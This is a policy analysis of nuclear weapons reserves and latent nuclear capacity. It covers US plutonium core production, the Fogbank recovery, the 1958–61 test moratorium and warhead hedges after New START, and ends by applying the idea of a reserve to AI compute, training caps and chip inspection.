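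The United States now plans to make plutonium cores at two sites, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Savannah River in South Carolina. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads. He told Congress that using two sites would reduce reliance on "single points of failure" (Williams 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). The Savannah River plant is still years from completion, and it would duplicate only one step in making a warhead.

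### Inspections that show where to aim

Schell wanted intrusive inspections to check that nobody was using the permitted plants to build weapons. He also suggested that countries could scatter their plants once someone began to rearm. Perkovich and Acton point out that the inspections would already have revealed where the plants were, so an enemy could destroy them before their owner could scatter them. Mazarr acknowledged that verification and survivability "trade off fairly directly" and was not sure anyone could resolve the conflict.

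Hiding a few spare plants would protect a reserve, but it would leave no basis for calling the reserves equal. Rivals that found a hidden plant could not tell whether its owner wanted insurance against an attack or planned to attack them. The owner would be just as unsure about any hidden plant it found on their side.

Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz proposed that countries spread their reserves among deep underground bunkers. They argued that tunneling technology is now good enough for this to greatly reduce the chance of a successful first strike. This is the most promising way around Mazarr's dilemma, because thick rock protects a bunker even when everyone knows where it is, so inspectors could visit without making the reserve much more vulnerable.

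Ford replies that a country would have to protect a working system, not just a set of parts sealed in separate caverns. A warhead assembled under a mountain must still reach an airfield or a port, and someone must be able to give orders to the crew carrying it. Blair's earlier research found that both Cold War superpowers struggled to make their command systems survive a nuclear attack, even with forces designed for that purpose. A disarmed country would have to protect its factories as well as its command system.

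Bunkers may also become easier to destroy. According to Williams, the American weapons laboratories are studying better ways to attack hard and deeply buried targets. In a disarmed world, a cheater would have to rebuild such weapons, which would probably take longer than building a simple bomb. Deep bunkers would therefore be most useful early in a race, when a reserve most needs protection and an attacker would have only conventional weapons or a few crude nuclear ones. Drell and Jeanloz's proposal could remove some of the temptation to strike first, though it would not make a reserve as safe as submarines at sea.

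Ford sees a possible benefit in this difficulty. If only a few rich countries could afford a well-protected reserve, fewer countries might keep one, and fewer would compete in a rearmament race. But some of today's smaller nuclear powers would then have little reason to disarm, because they would have to choose between a reserve that a stronger neighbor could destroy and no reserve at all.

### Relearning how to make plutonium cores

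A reserve can also fail without an attack. The United States made its plutonium cores at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado until 1989, when the plant closed because of severe contamination, partway through making cores for the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Cold War was ending, and nobody thought the country needed a replacement plant soon. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, however, engineers had to check the warheads by removing some cores and examining them. Los Alamos National Laboratory got the job of making new cores to replace the ones removed.

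Los Alamos had to develop new ways of machining, welding and inspecting plutonium because the old plant at Rocky Flats did not meet modern health and environmental rules. Rocky Flats had made wrought cores by shaping solid metal. Los Alamos had less space and needed fewer cores, so it cast them from molten metal. Cast plutonium is slightly weaker, and the W88 design left little room for error. Engineers could no longer settle their doubts with an underground nuclear test.

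The laboratory delivered its first core in 2003, but that core didn't pass NNSA's quality review until 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats closed. Many people with relevant experience still worked in the weapons laboratories during that time. "We could do it after ten years," one expert told Ford, "but it was really hard." The expert wondered whether anyone could do it after 20 years, or 50.

Los Alamos then let most of this capacity lapse. It made 31 cores for the W88 between 2007 and 2011, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026). NNSA acknowledged in its *Assessment of the Pit Production at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plan* (2021) that the country had made none since 2012 and had not been able to make more than ten a year since it lost Rocky Flats.

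### Fogbank

The recovery of Fogbank shows that good records may not be enough. Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in the W76, another submarine warhead. Journalists have speculated that it is an extremely light solid that fills part of the space between the warhead's two explosive stages. In 2000 the United States began planning to refurbish its W76 warheads, with work due to start in 2007. It then discovered that nobody could make Fogbank anymore. NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left.

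Engineers built a new process that met modern safety rules, but the material it produced was not quite right. They made acceptable Fogbank in 2008, at first without knowing what had solved the problem. Later research found that the original process had accidentally introduced an impurity that improved the material. The modern process kept that impurity out, so workers now add it on purpose.

The original Fogbank workers could not have recorded the importance of an impurity they didn't know about. Detailed records would have saved time, but someone who followed them with purer ingredients might still have failed. The case therefore supports the argument, which Perkovich and Acton took from MacKenzie and Spinardi, that some knowledge of how to make weapons lies in practice and cannot be recovered from documents.

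Perkovich and Acton see an opportunity in this, because governments could stop hiring weapons experts before disarming and keep only enough staff to look after the remaining warheads safely. Once the last generation of weapons workers had died, a former nuclear power would find building a bomb about as difficult as any other country would, and inspectors could worry less about hidden documents. Until then, inspectors could follow former weapons scientists' publications, although closer monitoring would intrude on the scientists' privacy. This plan would produce a slow, fading "surge capability" instead of a virtual arsenal, and it would suit governments that want a reserve only during a transition.

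Letting a reserve decay is a bad plan for anyone who relies on it to last. Some disarmament advocates like reserves because they expect the reserves to decay, so that the nuclear powers would eventually find they had forgotten how to rearm. Ford reports the objection that countries would not all forget at the same rate. Mazarr considered this an easy problem, since a difference of a few hundred weapons would not let either side disarm the other in a first strike. But in a world that starts from zero, a few hundred weapons could be decisive against some countries. Delay could matter even more than numbers. If a problem like Fogbank held up one country's rebuilding by a year, a rival that cheated would gain another year of monopoly.

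### Keeping people in practice

The American weapons laboratories worried about losing skills even in the 1990s, when the country still had thousands of warheads. About 34 percent of their scientists and engineers were over 50, compared with 20 percent nationally. At Los Alamos, some 60 percent of weapons designers were between 50 and 65. A study of earlier plant closures, quoted by Ford, observed that "knowledge walks out the door, and the best leave first." It may also be hard to persuade talented young people to spend a career preparing to build something their government hopes never to build.

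Some countries preserve skills by always keeping some weapons work going. The workforce at Britain's weapons establishment at Aldermaston had shrunk to about a third of its Cold War size by 2005, when the government paid for new facilities and a campaign to hire 1,000 scientists. The establishment also stretches its warhead projects over long production runs so that its experts always have work. Russia's constant remaking of warheads probably has a similar effect. But both methods require warheads, which a ban would forbid.

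The nearest substitute might be to make components, have inspectors count them, and then dismantle them. A country could also rehearse assembly and delivery without using real warheads. Inspectors would have to distinguish practice from rearmament, and an exercise held during a crisis could start the race to rearm that it was meant to prepare for. A treaty could limit exercises to dates agreed long in advance, but workers would get less practice responding to a surprise.

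Too little practice is dangerous in a different way. In 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew over the United States for several hours with nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody had meant to load. Air Force investigators blamed a decline in attention to nuclear work since 1991. Blair expected that crews rushing to restore weapons after years without experience would make more such mistakes.

Inspectors would need weapons experts too. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that its international authority carry out research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if someone discovered a new route to a bomb. A country that let all its designers retire might therefore be slower both to recognize a rival's breakout and to respond to it, which would increase both the detection time and the rebuild time in the model.

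### Paying for an idle factory

Reducing the number of weapons saves less money than one might expect. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered large cuts in the American arsenal, and warhead production fell by about half. A study the next year found that the size and cost of the weapons plants had hardly changed. Most of their costs are fixed, so a plant that makes no weapons still needs most of its buildings, equipment and staff.

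A country that relied entirely on a reserve might need larger plants than it has today. The Los Alamos core plant that Ford described in 2010 could make at most 80 cores a year, which was enough to maintain an existing arsenal. Some participants in RAND's 1993 study wanted to be able to build as many as 2,000 weapons within months. At that rate, making the cores for 2,000 weapons would take the plant 25 years. Stored cores would make up much of the shortfall, but a country that had given them up would need a far bigger plant.

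Governments may lose interest in paying for this capacity, especially if the ban is working. Peter Wilson feared that officials would take an "out of sight, out of mind" attitude and put off distant nuclear worries to deal with more immediate needs. There is some evidence for this even in the United States, which has a large arsenal. It has long required its Nevada test site to be ready to resume testing within two years of an order, but according to Ford, that readiness was for many years more theoretical than real.

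### American core production today

The United States is now trying to reverse this decline. In 2018 NNSA adopted a plan to make 30 cores a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River, and in 2019 Congress required it to reach the combined total of 80 a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the official aim is still to reach that rate "as close to 2030 as possible".

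Los Alamos finished its first core approved for the stockpile under this plan on October 1, 2024, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update*, which summarizes a report by the Energy Department's inspector general. NNSA has concluded that Savannah River can't make 50 cores a year by 2030. In 2025 an NNSA official told Congress that the plant would be ready for production by 2032, according to Exchange Monitor's *Savannah River pit facility design 90% complete in 2026, NNSA exec says*. Officials at the plant now expect its first core in 2035. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the plant's cost at more than $22 billion, according to Liang (2026), in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*.

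NNSA's other construction projects have had similar trouble. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that between 2023 and June 2025, the combined cost overrun on the agency's major projects under construction rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and their combined delays from 9 years to 30. The agency still processes uranium in a building from 1945. It is restoring its ability to make certain uranium parts and replacing some processes that it has not used for more than 30 years, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

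In his April 2026 testimony, Williams blamed decades of underinvestment for "the degradation and loss of critical capabilities". He asked for $4.9 billion for core production in the next budget year. Because Savannah River is so late, he wants Los Alamos to make at least 100 cores in total by the end of 2028, and eventually more than 60 a year. An internal NNSA memo from February set a faster target of 60 a year by the end of 2028. By August, Williams was saying that Los Alamos had progressed faster than anyone had thought possible, according to a report reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the laboratory.

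This record probably exaggerates how long an emergency effort would take. The United States has been rebuilding its plants under peacetime laws and budgets while thousands of warheads remain available. The wartime Manhattan Project produced its first weapons about three years after it began in 1942. The delays are better evidence of what happens when a country lets production stop and then tries to restart it. A government that wanted to rebuild within weeks or months would have to keep its plants running.

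Stored warhead cores may need much less attention than the skills to make them. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that most types of core would last at least 100 years. Its latest study, completed in March 2026, found that the cores are "aging slowly", with no changes that call the weapons' present performance into question, Liang reports. A country could therefore expect stored cores to work even after everyone who made them had died, which is another argument for keeping parts instead of relying on factories.

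Other parts do not last as well. Modern warheads use tritium, a radioactive gas that decays and needs regular replacement, so a reserve of modern warhead parts would still need a working tritium supply. American tritium production rose from 223 grams in 2007 to 3,300 grams in 2025, which Williams attributes to letting the workforce continue without interruption. Parts that workers can assemble within days also bring back the danger of a very fast race, and they give an attacker a few valuable storage sites to target.

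### How doubt makes reserves grow

Other governments can't easily tell how well the American effort is going. The law required NNSA to make at least 10 cores in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to say, because the information was classified. A disarmament treaty would presumably require governments to declare such numbers. But inspectors who counted every core would still struggle to judge how skilled the workers were, or how quickly a plant could increase its output.

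A cautious government will probably assume that its rival can rebuild faster than the evidence suggests, and enlarge its own reserve to be safe. Experts at Sandia National Laboratories gave similar advice after they took over production of neutron generators, recommending that a country build plants for the high end of the estimates when nobody knows how many weapons it will need. This is sensible for one country's planners, but if two rivals both do it, each will see the other building more capacity than it seems to need.

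Ford warns that this could become a vicious cycle. Governments that doubt the inspections will want spare plants, stored components, deeper bunkers and more frequent drills. These make inspection harder by adding places to search and activities that could conceal a breakout. Rivals then become less certain of what they face and add to their own reserves. Ford does not see how to break the cycle unless inspection and enforcement become so dependable that governments stop insisting on reserves as a condition of disarming.

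## What happened where states relied on latent or reserve capacity

At least one country has had nuclear weapons since 1945, so nobody has seen how reserves would work in a disarmed world. Fuhrmann concedes in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that designing a study to settle the dispute between Schell and his critics is close to impossible. The nearest evidence comes from countries that could have built a bomb but had not, and from nuclear powers that stopped testing or put some of their warheads in storage. In all these cases, at least one country still had finished weapons, which may explain part of what happened.

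### How Fuhrmann measures latent capacity

In March 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and said other countries could prevent this by keeping the peace. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has studied whether threats like this work.

Fuhrmann (2024) counts a country as having latent capacity if it has a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In a talk about his book *Influence without Arms*, he said he and his colleagues had identified about 250 such plants, from laboratories to commercial factories, in 33 countries. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. He could not be certain the list of plants was complete, and he was less confident about recent years because fewer secret documents from them have become public.

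Rivals may forget about a plant that is no longer running. Fuhrmann thinks that if Belgium and Argentina had both started building a bomb in the early 1980s, the race would have been close and Belgium might have won. Argentina was then working on fissile material, and other governments worried about an Argentine bomb. Fuhrmann found no sign that anyone worried about Belgium, which had closed its plutonium plant in 1974. A reserve that sat idle for decades might likewise stop deterring rivals, unless inspections or exercises reminded them that it existed.

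A country with latent capacity can threaten to acquire nuclear weapons without threatening to use them. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation, and American allies have often tried it on Washington. A country can also threaten to build a weapon and then use it against an attacker. He calls this deterrence by delayed attack, and it is the closest to what Schell proposed. A country very close to having a bomb may benefit from deterrence by doubt, because its rivals can't be sure it hasn't already built one. In the early 1990s the CIA thought there was an even chance that North Korea had one or two weapons. Fuhrmann suggests in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025) that this may have made some US officials more cautious in the 1994 crisis.

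The model of the window of advantage leaves out that people care less about harm that comes later. A leader who provokes a neighbor into building a bomb may have left office by the time the bomb is ready. Fuhrmann thinks this weakens deterrence by proliferation more than deterrence by delayed attack, since a nuclear attack would be horrific even a year late. But deterrence by delayed attack requires the attacker to think further ahead, and Michael Quinlan, a former British defense official, wrote in 2007 that it would be imprudent to count on every government in the world to do that.

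### What his statistics found

One of Fuhrmann's tests covers pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how closely their foreign policies agreed. He compared pairs in which one rival gained an enrichment or plutonium plant with similar pairs over the same years in which neither did. Agreement improved by 8 to 12 percent for at least six years if the country with the plant was not racing to build a bomb, but worsened by 10 to 32 percent if it was.

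Fuhrmann calls a program "unrestrained" if a country's leaders have decided to build a bomb, have made it a high priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to turn back. A country can consider building one and still count as restrained. His other tests, listed in *Reaping Rewards* (2024), cover fatal military disputes, international crises and deployments of US troops. Latent countries with restrained programs had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. Their rivals were also less likely to build nuclear weapons. Unrestrained programs deterred conflict less reliably and brought arms races and a risk of preventive attack.

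Voting at the UN is only distantly related to deterrence, since a rival that votes with a country slightly more often may still plan to attack it. Fuhrmann regards the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. He could code what a latent country was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals believed, and even officials in the same government disagreed about that. The case studies contain better evidence of beliefs. For example, a secret Brazilian document from 1978 described latent capacity as increasing the country's bargaining power, which shows that Brazilian officials expected the capacity to help them but not whether it did.

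The findings on restraint are encouraging for a reserve in quiet times, because it resembles a restrained program if inspectors can see that nobody has decided to build weapons. In a crisis, however, a government that activated its reserve would have decided to build a bomb and made it a high priority. Its program would then look much more like the unrestrained ones, which were more likely to provoke attacks and arms races.

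### Studies that disagree

Earlier research by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach examined military disputes directly, using data from 1945 to 2000. Countries with latent capacity were nearly 40 percent less likely to become targets, after allowing for other differences. The political scientists Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design, counted only violent disputes, and found no significant evidence that latent capacity protected countries. They did find that it made countries more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. They concluded that "latency by itself provides few security benefits."

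Averaging could explain part of this disagreement. If latent capacity helps restrained countries and hurts those racing for a bomb, a study that combines the two groups may find little effect. But Fuhrmann and Tkach also combined them and found a large effect. The result seems to depend a good deal on which disputes researchers count and how they choose their comparisons, so it would be rash to use either number to predict how well a reserve would deter.

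Scholars also disagree about how close to a bomb a country should be. Tristan Volpe, who studies how countries bargain with their nuclear programs, thinks a country is best placed when it can make fissile material but is not much closer than that. A country with less capacity struggles to make its threats believable, and one with more struggles to convince others that it will hold back if it gets what it wants. Fuhrmann thinks a country deters better the closer it is to a bomb, provided others believe in its restraint. Volpe was writing mainly about extracting concessions, but if his argument also applies to deterrence, a reserve that could produce weapons in days might alarm rivals even if its owner kept every promise.

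### When latent capacity drew an attack

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on another country's nuclear plants. In the most recent attacks, in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites despite Iran's short breakout time and its officials' threats to build a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that Iran's nuclear program invited the attacks, even though Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions for success.

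Those conditions are the means to make fissile material, stakes high enough to make the threat believable, and the ability to convince others that the country is not bent on arming. Two months before the bombing, Fuhrmann had identified the third as Iran's difficulty, because some American and Israeli officials already thought it was determined to build weapons. That is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because after any attack on a latent country one can say that the attacker must have doubted its restraint. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) kept the same three conditions and still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to meet them.

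After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash program to build a crude nuclear weapon by April 1991. Iraq had spent much of the previous decade building nuclear facilities, and Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, wondered whether it already had a bomb to use against his troops. The United States and its allies attacked anyway. They began bombing in January 1991 and drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait by the end of February, several weeks before Iraq's target date. Iraq might not have finished a weapon even if the war had lasted several more months.

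A well-prepared reserve would be faster than Iraq's improvised program, but Fuhrmann doubts that latent capacity can protect a country from a rapid invasion unless the country can assemble a bomb within days. He thinks no nonnuclear country can do that today. In 1939, for example, Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in a little over a month. Fuhrmann's evidence supports Waltz's worry about quick land grabs, though he is more optimistic than Waltz about latent deterrence in general.

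### India and Pakistan before 1998, and Japan in 2006

By about 1990, India and Pakistan could each probably have assembled a few nuclear weapons at short notice, though neither had openly deployed any. In 1990, a revolt in Kashmir led to a serious crisis between them that ended without war. Some scholars attribute this outcome to each government's fear of the other's nuclear capacity, while others doubt that either wanted a war.

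India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan began its own tests on May 28. Pakistan responded about as quickly as any advocate of a reserve could hope, but the prospect of a response had not stopped India. Indian leaders were also worried about China, a nuclear power since 1964, and Pakistan's restraint could not ease that worry. A threat to match a rival's weapons is weaker when the rival also wants them because of a third country. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year.

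Japan's capacity to build nuclear weapons has probably had more effect on its ally, the United States, than on its enemies. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* says Japan has deliberately kept a nuclear option open for decades. When North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, senior Japanese politicians, including the foreign minister, Taro Aso, said that Japan should at least discuss having its own. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe ruled this out. Within days the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, flew to Tokyo and repeated the American promise to defend Japan. She would very likely have gone anyway after the test, so it is hard to say how much the talk of a Japanese bomb added. That talk did not persuade North Korea to give up its program.

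Estimates of how quickly Japan could build a nuclear weapon varied widely. Japanese newspapers reported in late 2006 that an internal government study had found a prototype warhead would take three to five years, whereas American intelligence had put the time at one year in a 1999 estimate. Joe Biden, as vice president, later told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight". Such an exaggeration may help deterrence, but in a balance of reserves it would also give a rival a reason to enlarge its own reserve.

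### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

The nuclear powers once tried something close to a mutual halt that any of them could end. In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. They had no treaty and no inspectors. In December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but promised to give notice before it tested again. The halt still lasted almost three years in all.

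In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. His government announced the decision at the end of August, blaming Western policy over Berlin and the tests that France had begun in 1960. It resumed testing on September 1 and by early November had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever.

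The United States resumed underground testing on September 15, 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Large weapons had to be tested in the atmosphere, however, and the United States did not begin those tests until April 25, 1962, over the Pacific. The Soviet head start was therefore 14 days if any test counts, or 236 days if only atmospheric tests count. Like Iran's breakout time, its length depends on which capability is used as the end point.

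Poor readiness at the American laboratories caused only part of the delay. President Kennedy first proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, then ordered preparations in November, and did not announce that he would go ahead until March 2, 1962, about six months into the eight-month delay. In the terms of the earlier model, both L and R were large.

In his March speech, Kennedy said his government had looked into whether the United States could accept another moratorium while staying ready to test at any moment, and had found it impossible. He argued that a free country could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement. Kennedy had just dealt with a breakout, and his speech was an early statement of a worry about lost skills that events at Los Alamos later confirmed.

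Kennedy accepted a readiness requirement all the same. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted safeguards in return for supporting it. One safeguard required the United States to keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Neither country ever tested in the atmosphere again. The reserve may have helped deter violations, but both countries could keep testing underground, so neither had much to gain from cheating.

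The moratorium is good evidence that a party can prepare in secret and then break out openly, leaving the others months behind. We can't infer much from it about what a party would do with such a lead, because both sides had large arsenals throughout and the Soviet tests gave Khrushchev no monopoly he could use to demand surrender.

### Replacing stored warheads with factories

Under its 1994 "lead and hedge" policy, the United States stored warheads that it could return to service if relations with Russia soured or if another type of warhead turned out to be faulty. The later plan to replace some of these stored warheads with factories depended on a "responsive infrastructure", the Bush administration's 2002 term for laboratories and plants that could fix or produce warheads quickly enough.

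In *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence* (2014), Dallas Boyd, an analyst at a defense contractor, objected that hardly anyone had worked out how fast "quickly enough" was. He found one official who had given actual times, Linton Brooks, who presented them to the Senate in 2004 as head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Boyd compared those times with what the weapons laboratories and plants had managed in practice.

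| Task | Brooks's goal | Boyd's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a problem in existing warheads | 1 year | Probably much longer, because the warheads are spread among missiles, submarines and bombers |
| Adapt a warhead for a new purpose | 18 months | Just under two years in the mid-1990s, when the plants were in better condition |
| Design and produce a new warhead | 3 to 4 years | One new design every nine months, on average, between 1945 and 1992 |
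| Be ready for an underground test | 18 months | Two to three years |

Even if the plants met these goals, Boyd thought they would be too slow for a crisis. Kennedy was publicly discussing the possibility of nuclear war about a week after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962. Boyd also thought officials exaggerated how quickly they could use the stored warheads. William Perry told the Senate in 2010 that the United States could rapidly load thousands of them onto its missiles and bombers. But according to a Defense Department handbook, the readiest part of the inactive hedge would take 6 to 24 months to make available, and the rest up to five years.

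A government would also have to decide how sure it needed to be before it ordered a build-up. Boyd recalled that in 1976 a panel of outside experts reviewed the intelligence on Soviet forces and reached very different conclusions from the CIA's. He thought that if the United States expanded its arsenal on a false alarm, its leaders might afterwards refuse to relax, or might be so embarrassed that they relaxed too much.

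Boyd thought this plan could set off a race, a risk other critics have seen in weaponless deterrence. He acknowledged that the danger would be smaller, since the United States would add to a large arsenal over several years instead of going from none to a few within weeks. Russia might still doubt that faster American warhead production was a step toward disarmament, and might want to inspect the plants, which American officials would probably dislike very much.

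Boyd's most original objection concerns what politicians say to get funding for a reserve. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates argued that the United States could not reduce its stockpile and keep a credible deterrent unless it either resumed testing or modernized its warheads and plants. Congress and the administration then let the modernization fall several years behind schedule. Boyd asked whether, if Gates was right, officials would now admit that the deterrent was losing credibility. When a government tells voters that its safety depends on a new factory, its rivals hear this too, and they will notice if the factory is late.

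Boyd wanted the money spent first on keeping the deployed warheads reliable. He did not claim to know whether stored warheads, factories or a mixture would be the best hedge. His evidence about speed is stronger than his evidence about crises, because no American president had tried to use the responsive infrastructure during a crisis.

### Stored warheads after New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. Negotiators included unused launchers in the limit to make a sudden build-up harder. But the treaty didn't limit stored warheads, so each side had a large legal reserve of them when it expired. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates how many warheads each side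 could add.

| Force | Warheads it could add | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| US bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| US submarines | 400 to 500, or 800 to 900 if every missile is full | Many months, as each submarine returns to port |
| US land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Slower than the submarines; several years to refill 50 empty silos |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Relatively quickly |
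| Russian submarines | 200 to 300 | No estimate |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 | No estimate |

This is the kind of schedule Schelling wanted, listing numbers of weapons by date. At most, both deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely. A submarine whose missiles all carry the maximum load can't launch a small attack, and live weapons on bombers are more exposed to accidents and terrorists.

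*Running to Stand Still* (Kofman 2026) explains that Russia's reserve depends more on constantly rebuilding warheads, and America's more on storing them. Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, thinks Russia is limited mainly by its missiles, submarines and bombers. In September 2022 it had 540 of these deployed, and the United States had 659. Putting more warheads on the same number of missiles would not give American planners many more targets to worry about, and one former US official said the prospect didn't bother him "one bit".

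In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but he apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Kofman suspected the rumored talks reflected one part of the Trump administration not knowing what another was doing.

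American officials present their stored warheads as insurance. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, said in February that the United States had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use to deal with new threats. Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START, with the work to begin after March 1, 2026. In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's end on America's declared readiness to use its non-deployed capacity, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026).

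By early August, Russia and the United States were not discussing limits at all, and Russia saw no point in making new offers, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, Blinova (2026) reported for Sputnik in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*.

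Outsiders cannot easily tell how many stored warheads either side has loaded since February. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the two governments stopped exchanging treaty data in 2023. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but the images are much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists expects planners on both sides to make worst-case assumptions.

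The record before the treaty expired is more reassuring. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. Both sides could have responded to a large violation by loading stored warheads, as Kahn would have recommended. That may have discouraged cheating, but Kofman's account suggests simpler reasons for Russian restraint. Russia has few spare launchers and a weak economy, and it can keep up with the United States cheaply. It also had hundreds of missiles that would work whether or not the United States cheated, so it could wait and see.

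## What an AI reserve would consist of and how fast it could be used

Nobody appears to have proposed a deliberate, balanced reserve of AI capacity. The nearest idea is in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries if it had AI powerful enough to overpower them. The paper lists, as a question for future research, whether deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities would be a better way to reduce the risk of preventive war.

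The design below therefore borrows from the nuclear proposals. Inspectors would check that the parties had roughly equal means of resuming training, and each party would know approximately how long the others would need to resume.

Scher and colleagues propose almost the opposite. Under their draft agreement, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. The agreement's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year, so that no party could stockpile enough for a quick breakout.

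*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* comes closer to describing a reserve. It recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data center. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months, so members could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead, but only if they still have chips to use when they leave.

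### The draft agreement's limits

The Scher draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, because many of those models are already stronger than anything the cap would allow. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

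The ban starts slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

Under their rules, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor, would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all their groups of chips above this limit. Companies could keep ownership of the chips, and big data centers could stay where they are.

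Inspectors would then have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so one option is to connect the chips with cables too slow for practical large-scale training. If inspectors could not be confident about what a site was being used for, its owner would have to switch off the chips in front of them.

Scher and colleagues want chips in a few known places partly because other countries could then disable them more easily. A reserve would need protection against that kind of attack, so its designers could borrow the draft's counting rules but might want to arrange the chips differently.

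### The parts of a reserve

A warhead reserve consists mostly of things an inspector can weigh or count, whereas several important parts of an AI reserve are information, and another is people. The times in this table are rough judgments, except the construction times for data centers and an entire chip industry.

| Part | How soon a party could use it | Does it decay? | Can inspectors count it? | Can a party copy it? |
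|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Days or weeks if they are already running models; longer from storage | Yes, within several years | Mostly, at large sites | No |
| Sites and power | At once if kept ready; about 4 to 12 months if new | Slowly | Yes | Only by building more |
| Stored weights | Almost at once | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Training methods and data | Almost at once if well recorded | Unwritten know-how does | No | Yes |
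| Staff | Weeks if they are in practice | Yes | Roughly | Only by training more people |
| Chip factories | Months if running; a decade or more from nothing | Probably, if idle | Yes | With great difficulty |

AI chips held in reserve could earn money by running existing models for customers, whereas a government with a virtual nuclear arsenal has to pay for a plant it hopes never to use. Because the chips would be in use, their operators would also notice when they broke. But a government might hesitate to divert them to training, because that would interrupt services that businesses rely on. Chips also typically stay in use for only a few years, so a government would need a steady supply of new ones to keep its reserve the same size.

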